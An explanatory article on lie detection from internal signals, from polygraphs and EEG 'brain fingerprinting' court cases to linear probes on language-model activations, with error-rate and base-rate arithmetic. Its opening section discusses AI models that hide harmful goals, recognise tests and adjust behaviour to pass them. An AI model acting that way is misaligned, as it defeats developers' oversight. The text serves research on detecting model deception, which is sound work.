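# Brain-based lie detection as a precedent for reading the motives of AI systems

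## What a lie detector that reads internal states measures

Lie detection from internal signals means trying to tell whether someone is deceiving by measuring what happens inside them, instead of judging their words or manner. The best-known instrument is the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance during questioning. In the late 1980s researchers began recording brain activity as well, first with electrodes on the scalp and, from about 2000, with MRI scanners. More recently, researchers have applied the same idea to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by trying to work out from the numbers a model computes internally whether its output is a lie.

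Lie detectors appeal partly because people are bad at spotting lies without them. *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012), a review by a medical researcher and a law professor, reports that the average person spots lies face to face only modestly better than chance.

### From a lie to a verdict

Each of these instruments detects lies indirectly, through a chain of steps. A mental state usually causes some process in the body, brain or network; the process produces a signal that an instrument can record; a classifier, either a human scorer or a computer program, turns the signal into a score; and someone uses the score to judge whether the subject lied. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the report of an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes one version for the polygraph, in which lying causes psychological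 arousal, which in turn causes physical arousal; the machine records the bodily response; and an examiner or a program combines the recordings into an index of truthfulness.

The examiner has to reason backwards along this chain, from the pulse to the lie. Even if lying always raised the pulse, a raised pulse would point to a lie only if little else raised it during the test, and a truthful person who fears a false accusation also has a fast pulse. The National Research Council adds that people's bodies express arousal differently, and that there is no good evidence that lying has the same psychological significance for everyone.

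Two kinds of evidence can support such a test. Criterion validity, or accuracy, is how often the results match the truth when researchers know independently who is lying. Construct validity is evidence that the test works in the way its theory describes, and it matters most where nobody has measured accuracy. The National Research Council argues that if a polygraph catches volunteers who lie about a mock crime, the result applies to similar people in similar situations. No systematic trial has tested spies and terrorists, the main targets of security screening, and they have reasons to invent ways to beat the test that no trial included. AI researchers have a similar gap. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, concedes that the field lacks examples of the systems it worries about most, highly capable models with harmful goals.

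### Polygraph, EEG, fMRI and probe

A polygraph examiner compares a person's reactions only with that same person's other reactions, because resting levels and reactivity vary too much between people. In the comparison question format, the examiner mixes questions about the crime with comparison questions that an innocent person will probably worry or lie about, such as whether he ever stole from someone who trusted him. The theory is that a guilty person reacts more to the questions about the crime, while an innocent person reacts at least as much to the comparison questions. In the concealed information format, the examiner asks whether the victim's dress was red, yellow or blue, and someone who was at the scene should react most to the right colour. This format detects recognition, because only a person who knows the detail has anything to react to.

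Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp. Lie detection with EEG uses the concealed information format. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* explains that the brain handles known, relevant information differently from unknown or irrelevant information. The usual sign of this difference is the P300, a response that appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a rare or meaningful item. The classifier compares the response to details of the crime with the response to invented details. EEG costs less than a scanner and times brain activity more precisely, but locates it poorly.

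Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates brain activity indirectly. Firing neurons need oxygen, and the scanner detects the magnetic difference between blood that carries oxygen and blood that has given it up, producing an image of the whole brain every few seconds. The images show relative change, so researchers have to subtract one condition from another, typically the truthful answers from the lies. Langleben and Moriarty stress that this "cognitive subtraction" assumes the two conditions are identical in everything except the lie. If the lies also demand more memory or attention, the subtraction captures those as well. The location of the activity also doesn't establish which process caused it. Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues (2016), in *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a brief for a research network on law and neuroscience, point out that a single brain region often serves several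 mental processes.

For a language model the signal is a set of activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has its own long list of numbers. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fed simple factual statements to a model one at a time. In the model Llama 3 8B they took the list at the twelfth layer over the final token, 4,096 numbers in all, because true and false statements lay furthest apart there. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to such lists. In its linear form it computes

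score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w a list of weights learned from labelled examples and b a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the statement. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

A probe can learn the wrong direction and still do well on its training examples. Bürger and colleagues model the activations for a statement, in slightly simplified notation, as

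a ≈ m + t g + t n h

Here m is the average for the topic, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for one containing "not". The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while h reverses under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns roughly g + h, because the two can't be distinguished in that data. True and false negated statements differ along g − h instead, so the probe fails to separate them, and testing it on plain statements would not reveal this.

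### False statements, beliefs, recognition and intentions

Suppose a night guard tells the police, "I locked the back door." The statement may be false, he may believe it is false, he may recognise the crowbar the burglars used, and he may mean to steer suspicion away from a cousin. Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. If he misremembers, he says something false without lying. He may recognise the crowbar because he found it. He may also protect his cousin using only carefully chosen true sentences.

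Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, and note that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. Their example for AI is a model that developers have trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It would give the same answer if it had come to believe the claim, or if it had learned the reply as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense of asserting anything false.

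Published work often conflates the different things a lie detector might measure. Bürger and colleagues define lying as knowingly outputting false statements and call their method lie detection, but their training labels record whether statements that the model reads, rather than asserts, are true. The probe therefore learns at best how the model represents truth. Inferring a lie from this requires the further premise that when a model outputs a sentence it represents as false, it does so knowingly. That premise may well be right, and the paper does go on to test the probe on lies that models generate themselves.

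In humans, too, the signal may reflect what a person believes rather than what is true, so an honestly mistaken witness could pass a test based on it. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2010 memory experiment by Jesse Rissman and co-workers in which brain activity was similar whether people correctly recognised a face or wrongly believed they had seen it before.

Intention is the hardest of the four to measure. Strategic deception, a common term in AI research, means systematically trying to cause false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome. A detector trained on isolated false sentences has no examples of an attempt to deceive or of the outcome it was meant to achieve. Polygraph screening of job applicants has a related problem, because the employer wants to know what the applicant will do later. The National Research Council looked for a theory connecting, for example, past drug use with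 a future leak of secrets, and found neither an explicit theory nor appropriate evidence for one.

A vague target also makes the accuracy figures unreliable. Among the first 2,000 people tested in the US Department of Energy's security screening programme, 85 showed a "significant response", and the department cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions. Officials told the National Research Council that the programme was meant to find serious breaches. By that standard, all 85 were false alarms, unless someone was hiding something worse. Examiners tended to count the admissions as hits, which made the test appear to have no false alarms. But if minor infractions count, the test missed everyone who had committed one and passed, and the council repeatedly heard that almost everyone with a clearance had committed at least one.

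### Counting the errors

Once researchers have chosen the target, they can count errors, provided they have ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which cases were lies. In the invented counts below, a detector has judged 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies.

| | Lies | Honest statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

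Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 0.10. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or 0.90.

The invented detector judges 890 of 1,000 statements correctly, an accuracy of 89 percent, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 90 percent. Balanced accuracy removes this distortion by averaging sensitivity and specificity. It is 0.85 for the invented detector and 0.50, the same as guessing, for the one that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy does not measure how likely a flagged statement is to be a lie. Only 80 of the 170 flagged statements are lies, a positive predictive value of 47 percent, and this figure falls further as lies become rarer.

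All these numbers depend on the detector's threshold. Lowering it makes the detector catch more lies but also flag more honest speakers. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. This number is also the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counted as half.

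A detector with a given AUROC can have very different error rates, depending on where its users set the threshold. The National Research Council gives the example of a test with an AUROC of 0.8. At a balanced threshold, it classifies 72.5 percent of liars and 72.5 percent of truthful people correctly. A "friendly" threshold catches half the liars and falsely accuses 12 percent of truthful people, while a "suspicious" one catches 88 percent of liars but falsely accuses half of truthful people. The council calls setting the threshold a policy choice, and found that the government agencies it spoke to had little awareness that they were making one. Some AI papers therefore report sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate, often 1 percent, which shows how a detector would perform if its users could tolerate few false alarms.

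### When an American court may hear the result

For a century, courts in the United States have had to decide whether juries may hear lie-detection evidence. The older rule comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie test based on blood pressure. Under *Frye*, which some states still follow, a novel scientific technique must be generally accepted in its field before a jury may hear evidence based on it.

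Federal courts now follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made the trial judge a gatekeeper for scientific evidence. The judge considers the technique's known or potential error rate, whether it can be tested or has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. These factors are a guide, and no single one is decisive.

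The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) governs expert testimony. It requires the party offering an expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The party does not have to prove that the expert's conclusion is correct. The committee notes printed with the rule add considerations closely relevant to lie detection, including whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations and whether the gap between the data and the opinion is too wide. A test that works on average in a laboratory can fail on that last point when an expert applies it to one defendant.

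Rule 403 separately lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence if its probative value (its power to prove the point at issue) is substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury. A federal appeals court cited both rules in 2012 when it upheld the exclusion of an fMRI lie test. For Langleben and Moriarty, the error rate connects the legal standard with the scientific one. They take it to include the test's predictive power in the relevant population, which a court needs in addition to accuracy within each subject.

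### Why AI developers want evidence from inside

Developers mostly judge a language model by giving it tasks and observing its behaviour. This works well for finding ordinary faults, but poorly when a model has a hidden goal, can tell when it is being tested and is capable enough to adjust its behaviour. Good behaviour is evidence of good motives only to the extent that a well-meaning model is more likely to show it than a deceptive one. If both would pass every test, then passing more tests doesn't make it any more likely that the model is well-meaning.

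Cooney and colleagues observe that bad behaviour can also be ambiguous, because a single dangerous action may be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm. They reason that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of such a goal across many contexts to pursue it coherently without being caught, and that a detector could look for this awareness. They would like to support claims of the form "this model does not believe it has goal G" with a probability of at least 95 percent, but they judge current detectors far from good enough.

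The same paper gives reasons not to rely entirely on detecting beliefs. Developers ultimately need to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, and a detector that picks up only general misbehaviour could still help alongside other checks. The researchers also think it is likely possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, even when honest. Such a model could deny the goal without lying, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

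## Polygraph screening and the problem of rare liars

American security agencies have relied on the polygraph to vet their staff, although American judges have mostly kept it out of court. The National Research Council described this split in its 2003 report. It exists partly because agencies value the admissions the test produces as well as its accuracy. Accuracy matters to both courts and agencies, and how far anyone can trust a failed test depends heavily on the share of people tested who are lying.

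### How the comparison question test works

In a comparison question test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to accusatory questions about the crime with their reactions to broader questions about past wrongdoing. If the reactions differ too little to judge whether the person is lying, the result is inconclusive. Examiners commonly ask neutral questions as well, according to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998).

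The method assumes that an accusation troubles an innocent suspect less than a vague question about his past. The National Research Council considers a plausible alternative, that innocent people who fear a false accusation react to it much as liars do. Far more is at stake in real cases than in a laboratory, and these higher stakes should widen the gap between liars and truth-tellers if the test's theory is right, but make more innocent people fail if the alternative is right. The council found too little data to decide. Only one of the laboratory studies it reviewed had stakes that mattered to the subjects beyond the experiment, and that study was too small to be useful.

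The bodily reactions a polygraph records are not specific to lying, so a better machine would not remove this ambiguity. The council cites evidence that truthful people may react in the way examiners expect of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. People can also consciously alter every signal the polygraph records, which makes countermeasures possible. The council therefore expected further work on the technique to bring only modest gains.

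### From *Frye* to *Scheffer*

James Alphonso Frye, the defendant in the D.C. Circuit case *Frye v. United States* (1923), was tried for murder after confessing and then retracting his confession. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) recounts that the psychologist William Moulton Marston claimed he could prove the confession was false. Marston's test tracked systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat, on the theory that emotion changes it. Frye's lawyer offered an expert to testify to the result, but the trial judge refused, and Frye was convicted of second-degree murder. His lawyers appealed only the refusal, which the appeals court upheld because the test had not gained general acceptance in its field. Federal and state courts uniformly used the same rule to exclude polygraph evidence until shortly before 1998.

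Edward Scheffer, an airman, worked as an informant on drug cases for the US Air Force. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample and, before the result came back, took a polygraph test in which he denied having used illegal drugs since enlisting. The examiner found no sign of deception, but the urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken the drug, and he wanted to present the polygraph result as evidence. The two results are compatible, since someone who unknowingly took a drug can honestly deny using it. But a military rule barred all polygraph evidence, and the court-martial convicted him.

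Eight of the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that this rule did not violate Scheffer's constitutional right to present a defence. Justice Thomas, writing for all eight on this point, found no scientific consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable. The estimates he cited ran from about 87 percent accuracy in laboratory studies to little better than a coin toss in field studies. The justices concluded that a blanket ban was not arbitrary when experts were so divided. The ban also left Scheffer free to give his own account of events, and excluded only an expert's opinion that he was honest.

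Thomas also argued that polygraph evidence might lead jurors to stop judging for themselves who is truthful, because the examiner's opinion seems scientifically infallible. Only three other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it is a plurality view and not a holding of the Court. The same four justices worried that disputes about the test would prolong trials. Justice Kennedy and the three justices who joined him voted to uphold the ban but rejected the argument about the jury, which they thought demeaned jurors. They doubted that a total ban was wise, and they thought the government was inconsistent in attacking the polygraph in court while using it extensively for security decisions. Thomas answered in the main opinion that screening has less severe consequences than a criminal trial.

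*Scheffer* therefore allows governments to ban polygraph evidence but does not require them to. At the time, most states had a ban, New Mexico generally admitted the evidence, and some federal appeals courts left the decision to trial judges. Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, cited many studies in which the polygraph was 85 to 90 percent accurate, and noted that its accuracy was 70 percent even in critics' studies. He added that the test misjudges innocent people more often than guilty ones, so passing results are more trustworthy than failing ones.

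### The studies behind the 2003 report

The National Research Council's committee found 194 separate studies of polygraph accuracy. Its criteria included independent knowledge of the truth, a mix of guilty and innocent subjects, and scorers who did not know which subjects were guilty. Only 57 met minimal standards and gave usable figures, and few of those reached the quality that the main American science funders usually require.

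Fifty of the 57 were laboratory studies, typically of mock crimes, and their subjects were mainly students, military trainees and other volunteers. The council summarised each set of results with an accuracy index, its name for the area under the ROC curve. The laboratory median was 0.86, with the middle half of values between 0.81 and 0.91. The other seven studies used 582 tests from the files of real investigations and had a median of 0.89. Among studies with a false positive rate of roughly 10 percent, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

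The council concluded that tests about specific incidents can distinguish lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people with no training in beating them. It also judged that the published figures overstate accuracy in practice. Medical tests seldom perform as well in general use as in their first evaluations, because ordinary patients and clinics vary more than those in a trial, and the council expected the same of the polygraph.

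Field studies are also biased because researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and the polygraph result affects who confesses. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and 60 fail. Interrogators press those 60 until 30 confess, while the 40 who passed go home and never confess. A researcher who studies only the cases confirmed by confession will find that all 30 guilty people failed the test, and will report a sensitivity of 100 percent when the true figure is 60 percent.

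### Why screening is harder

All 57 studies concerned specific incidents. In four of them the researchers followed a mock crime with the general questions used in screening, but the subjects still had one precise, recent act to lie about. The council found only one field study of real screening, which was flawed but had results consistent with lower accuracy.

A screening examiner doesn't know what the employee may have done, so he has to ask a general question, such as whether the employee has had any unauthorised foreign contacts. This makes the accusatory question more like a comparison question, which also asks about the past in general terms, and may shrink the contrast the test depends on. The employee may also be unsure which answer is true. The council's example of a trivial breach is leaving a classified computer without its secure screen saver to go to the bathroom. Two people who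 have both done this may disagree about whether it counts, and so react differently to the same question.

Guilt is also far rarer in screening than in the studies of specific incidents, where often about half the subjects were guilty, and almost always more than a fifth. Nobody knows the rate of espionage among government employees, but the council noted that one major spy had been caught in the FBI, out of perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history.

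### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show how the rarity of spies affects screening results, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it thought a real polygraph could achieve. It calculated the results for a "suspicious" threshold, which fails many people, and a "friendly" one, which fails few.

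| Threshold and result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Suspicious: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Friendly: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Friendly: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

At the suspicious threshold, the agency catches eight of the ten spies but must investigate 1,606 people to find them. At the friendly threshold, it investigates only 41 people but misses eight of the spies. The friendly test still classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, slightly fewer than if the agency passed everyone.

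The share of failures who are spies is the positive predictive value, and Bayes' rule gives it for any base rate. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Among N people there are bN liars, of whom sbN fail, and (1 − b)N honest people, of whom f(1 − b)N fail. Dividing the liars who fail by everyone who fails, N cancels and leaves

PPV = s b / (s b + f (1 − b))

At the suspicious threshold s is 0.80, f is 1,598/9,990 or about 0.16, and b is 0.001. The formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5 percent. The same rule is easier to remember in terms of odds:

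odds of lying after a fail = odds before the test × s / f

At this threshold s/f is 5, so a failed test makes the odds of lying five times higher, whatever they were before. A suspect with even odds of guilt goes to 5 to 1. An employee who starts at 1 to 999 goes to 5 to 999, and is still almost certainly loyal. Applying the formula with both thresholds held fixed gives these values:

| Base rate of lying | PPV, suspicious | PPV, friendly | False alarms per liar caught, suspicious |
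|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 98% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 34% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2,000 |

The council also considered a less favorable case, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 that catches half the liars. A suspect with a 50 percent prior chance of guilt who fails this test has an 81 percent chance of being guilty, while an employee who fails it, from a population with one spy in 1,000, has a 0.4 percent chance of being a spy. The council warned against taking the exact numbers literally because they assume a particular ROC curve shape, but it thought no credible shape would change their order of magnitude. The same arithmetic applies to any detector used to search for rare lies, including one that scans AI transcripts.

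Passing can also mislead. At the friendly threshold, it lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 10 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000. Yet the council found that many polygraph and counterintelligence officials believed anyone who passes is cleared. It also inferred that several agencies were using friendly thresholds. The Department of Defense reported that only 3 percent of 8,784 examinations produced significant responses or substantive information, whereas about 16 percent of entirely loyal staff would fail under a suspicious threshold like the council's. The council judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have escaped detection for much of that time even if he had taken three such tests over 15 years.

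Doctors often follow a weak screening test with a more accurate one, such as a biopsy after a mammogram. The polygraph has no such second test, so the remaining option is a detailed investigation of everyone who fails. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in employee screening. The Department of Energy, whose programme had prompted much of the debate, ended general screening of applicants and employees on 30 October 2006 (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

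### Deterrence and confessions

Defenders of screening reply that a test can be useful without being accurate. If employees believe the polygraph works, some will be afraid to break the rules and others will confess when an examiner confronts them. In the Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), a former CIA officer who oversaw staff vetting says that when an examiner suggests a chart looks odd, applicants admit to old drug use or undeclared relationships that they had not planned to mention. The National Research Council accepted that screening probably has some value of this kind.

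The reply is much weaker as a defence of the polygraph itself. The council found plenty of anecdotes about confessions but no evidence that people confess more readily when attached to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is real, a trick psychologists call a bogus pipeline. A field experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning examinees to a real or fake test, but the council found that nobody had run such an experiment. The confessions don't establish the test's accuracy either. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) points out that many are false, perhaps because people who have failed hope to soften the consequences.

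Even true confessions come only from people willing to confess, which a committed spy may not be. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

Deterrence is harder to assess, because a deterred spy leaves no trace. The council suggested comparing security violations among employees retested at different intervals, but it had little scientific evidence to draw on. Deterrence also depends on employees overrating the test. Security officials take the test too, but they need to know how weak it is. If they also overrate it, they may relax other precautions. The defence therefore supports, at most, using the polygraph as a prop in an interview. It gives no reason to treat a failed test as evidence against a particular person, yet the former CIA officer reports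 that agencies have halted clearances over strong reactions without any documented disqualifying conduct.

### Leak investigations in 2026

The US government still uses the polygraph widely. Officials with access to top-secret files or special programmes commonly take one every few years to renew their clearances, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, by Swan, Entous and Haberman, reports that in the summer of 2026 investigators also tested roughly 50 members of the military's Joint Staff about leaks to journalists, including reports that the Iran war had depleted US munitions. At the Justice Department, the attorney general's chief of staff reportedly used the threat of testing to seek confessions, giving political appointees 48 hours to admit to leaking or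 face possible lie detector tests.

Polygraphs are better suited to a leak inquiry than to routine screening, because investigators can ask about a specific disclosure that few people could have made. Suppose one person in a group of 50 is the leaker, a base rate of 2 percent. At the National Research Council's suspicious threshold, about eight of the 49 innocent people would fail on average. Two of CBS News' sources said that none of the several dozen officials tested had failed the questions about leaking. That would be unsurprising if the examiners used a friendly threshold and none of the officials was the leaker. But a leaker would also have had about an 80 percent chance of passing at the council's friendly threshold.

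## EEG memory tests in American and Indian courts

The concealed information test looks for a memory instead of a lie, so it doesn't depend on how a suspect reacts to being accused. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, considers it the only method of its kind with a proper scientific basis. Western police rarely use it, but two men convicted of murder brought an EEG version to courts in Iowa and Oklahoma, and a related test helped to convict a woman in India.

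### Probes, irrelevant items and targets

The examiner starts with a detail that only the culprit and the police should know. If the thief took a ring, the ring is the probe. The examiner adds plausible alternatives, called irrelevant items, perhaps a necklace, an earring, a watch and a brooch. He then presents all five one at a time and repeats them in different orders.

This design lets the examiner work out in advance how often chance will incriminate an innocent person. If no item stands out, the probe has a one in five chance of producing the largest response. Over six independent questions, the chance that it does so at least four times is

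15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percent, and further questions can lower it. The comparison question test allows no such calculation. But the figure is wrong if the suspect has heard about the ring from a newspaper or a detective. It is also wrong if an item matters to him for some unrelated reason.

The EEG version adds a third kind of item, the target. The examiner tells the subject to press one button when the target appears and another for everything else. This keeps the subject's attention on the screen and shows the examiner how the subject's P300, the brain response to rare or meaningful items, looks for an item the subject certainly recognises. To a subject without guilty knowledge, the probe is another irrelevant item.

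On any single trial, unrelated brain activity can hide the P300, so the examiner averages many trials. Averaging preserves the response to the item but reduces random background activity by a factor of the square root of the number of trials, or about sevenfold for 48 trials. The examiner then compares the average waves for the probe, the target and the irrelevant items. He infers that the subject recognised the probe if its wave resembles the target's, and that the subject did not if it resembles the wave for irrelevant items.

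### Forty tests without an error

*The Truth Will Out* (Farwell and Donchin, 1991) reports the best-known trial of this method. Twenty volunteers each took part in one of two mock espionage scenarios, in which they passed a briefcase to a confederate. The researchers tested everyone on both scenarios, so each person served once as a guilty subject and once as an innocent one. Short phrases appeared on a screen for 0.3 seconds each, one every 1.55 seconds. Probes made up 17 percent of the trials, targets another 17 percent and irrelevant items the rest. One probe might be the operation's code name, "donkey", shown among the names of other animals.

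The researchers decided each case by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular trials recorded. In a test like this one, a computer draws trials at random from the recording, with repeats allowed, averages them and checks which wave the probe's wave resembles. It does this many times. The examiner gives a verdict if nearly all the draws agree and calls the case indeterminate if they are split.

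Farwell and Donchin reached a verdict in 35 of the 40 tests, and all 35 were correct. The other five were indeterminate. In a second experiment, they used details of real offences to test four people who had had minor brushes with the law, each on their own offence, and again made no errors.

A perfect score on so few tests doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. Only 17 of the verdicts concerned innocent subjects, and if the true false positive rate were 16 percent, all 17 would still be correct about one time in 20.

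The subjects also had unusually good memories of the crime. Rosenfeld, a psychologist who also develops P300 tests, points out in the critique *Brain Fingerprinting* (2005) that the researchers had drilled each volunteer on the details until they got them all right. Nobody can do this with a suspect who denies the crime. The four people in the second experiment had already admitted their offences and had probably gone over them many times with investigators, teachers and parents.

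### The dispute over "brain fingerprinting"

Farwell left academic research and founded a company to sell the technique as "brain fingerprinting". The company's website claimed a record of 100 percent accuracy. Farwell said that his newer method measured the MERMER, his name for a response that includes the P300, a later negative wave and changes in the frequencies of the EEG. He reported that this method eliminated the indeterminate cases.

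Rosenfeld's main objection is that no other laboratory could repeat Farwell's analysis, because Farwell had not disclosed how he combined the components, even in his patents. The sources he cited for the MERMER's accuracy were patents, private presentations to the CIA, a conference abstract and his doctoral thesis. Farwell and a colleague, Smith, did report a MERMER experiment in a 2001 paper, but it had only six subjects, and they warned against generalising from so small a sample.

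Other laboratories had mixed results with P300 tests. Rosenfeld gives these detection rates for people who had the relevant knowledge:

| Setting | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Farwell and Donchin's trained volunteers | 90% |
| Rosenfeld's own laboratory, typical range | 80–95% |
| Details picked up incidentally, Rosenfeld's laboratory | 40% |
| Mock crime details, another American group | 27–47% |
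| Guilty subjects in a Japanese police field study | 48% |

Farwell dismissed the Japanese result because the police had recorded from a different place on the scalp. Rosenfeld replied that P300s at the two sites usually correlate almost perfectly, and that the Japanese team had based its work on the 1991 paper. Rosenfeld also anticipated the defence that Farwell's electronic filters were better than other people's. The paper supporting that claim had compared filters on real recordings, where nobody knows what the true P300 looks like. Donchin, Farwell's former supervisor and co-author, agreed with Rosenfeld about this flaw.

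The argument continued after Farwell published a review of the field in 2012. *Concealed information detection, brain fingerprinting and the P300*, a critical comment on the review, accuses him of misrepresentation and counts 30 participants across three of his studies, including the 24 from 1991. The tests produced 48 correct verdicts, six indeterminate results and no errors. These results are promising for a laboratory method, but the sample is much too small to support a claim of near-perfect accuracy in criminal cases.

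Rosenfeld is a competitor as well as a critic, and much of the wider evidence for P300 tests comes from his laboratory. Ben-Shakhar cites a meta-analysis of laboratory studies in which the average gap between people with and without the tested knowledge was 2.55 standard deviations for the P300 and 1.73 for skin conductance. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, 2.55 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.96. Rosenfeld's laboratory produced 80 percent of the P300 studies.

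### Harrington: a new trial for another reason

In July 1977 someone shot and killed John Schweer, a night watchman at a car dealership in Council Bluffs, Iowa. A jury convicted Terry Harrington, who was 17 at the time, mainly on the word of an alleged accomplice who had already named three other men. In 2000 Harrington asked an Iowa district court to set the conviction aside. He offered three kinds of new evidence: witnesses who had taken back their testimony, police reports that his lawyers had never seen, and a brain fingerprinting test.

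Farwell testified that Harrington's brain contained information consistent with his alibi but none about the murder. The district court heard this evidence but refused relief. On appeal, the Iowa Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Terry J. Harrington v. State of Iowa* (2003). It found that the state had violated his right to a fair trial by withholding eight police reports, most of them about another suspect, whom witnesses had seen near the dealership with a shotgun and a dog. The justices described the brain test in a footnote and gave it "no further consideration", because they didn't need it to decide the appeal.

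The case therefore shows that a trial-level court heard the evidence, but not whether the test works. Farwell's website nevertheless included an announcement that a court had ruled the technique admissible, although other pages were worded more cautiously.

Rosenfeld found serious problems with the test. Farwell had written the items and tested Harrington more than 20 years after the murder. A guilty man could have forgotten details of the getaway route by then, or never noticed them. Harrington also had two decades to rehearse his alibi, so he would recognise its details whether or not it was true. In the original recording, the probe and the target both produced an early peak of about the same size, but only the target produced a second one. An analysis of both peaks might have incriminated Harrington, while one that started between them would clear him. Farwell didn't disclose which part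 of the recording he had analysed.

Even a properly run test could have provided only weak evidence of Harrington's innocence. Suppose the test detects 48 percent of guilty people, as in the Japanese field study, and never incriminates an innocent one. Then 52 percent of guilty people and all innocent people get the result "information absent". That result multiplies the odds of innocence by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. A long delay between the crime and the test would weaken the evidence further, because more guilty people would have forgotten the details.

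### Slaughter: the missing report

Jimmie Ray Slaughter was on death row in Oklahoma for two murders when Farwell tested him in February 2004. Farwell reported "information absent" with at least 99 percent confidence. One of Slaughter's lawyers told the ABA Journal, in *Truth To Tell*, that he hoped to prove the method reliable enough for Oklahoma's courts.

The state's Court of Criminal Appeals rejected Slaughter's application in January 2005. In *Opinion Denying Second Application for Post-Conviction Relief and Evidentiary Hearing*, Judge Lumpkin wrote that Farwell had promised a full report within weeks, but the court still had not received it six months later. The court had only his affidavit, with no list of the details he had tested and no account of who had chosen them. Slaughter's lawyers also had not backed up Farwell's statements about peer review, error rates and general acceptance.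 According to a 2001 report by the US government's audit office, Farwell had acknowledged that the MERMER had not undergone independent peer review and was not well accepted by scientists.

The court also found the result odd, and Lumpkin called it "at the very least, curious". An expert had described the important facts of the crime scene at trial while Slaughter sat in the courtroom, so he should have recognised them whether or not he was guilty. If Farwell used those facts as probes, the failure to find any recognition suggests that the test missed a memory or that Slaughter had forgotten what he heard.

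The judges held that Slaughter had raised the claim too late, because the science was older than he said. They also found too little evidence that brain fingerprinting, based solely on the MERMER, would pass the *Daubert* test. They accepted that scientists had apparently recognised the P300 for many years, so their doubts concerned Farwell's product more than the brain response. Slaughter applied again within weeks. In his *Opinion Denying Third Application for Post-Conviction and Other Relief*, Lumpkin noted that the report was still missing, gave the test no weight and called it "likely inadmissible". He added that the test was less significant, even if accurate, because prosecutors had also argued that Slaughter had an accomplice.

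### India: a conviction, then a rule about consent

On 12 June 2008, a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic, partly on the basis of a brain test. The Indian neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan developed the test, which is called the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature test, or BEOS. The subject wears scalp electrodes and listens in silence to statements that describe the crime in the first person. Software then looks for activity that supposedly appears when people remember doing something, but not when they only know about it.

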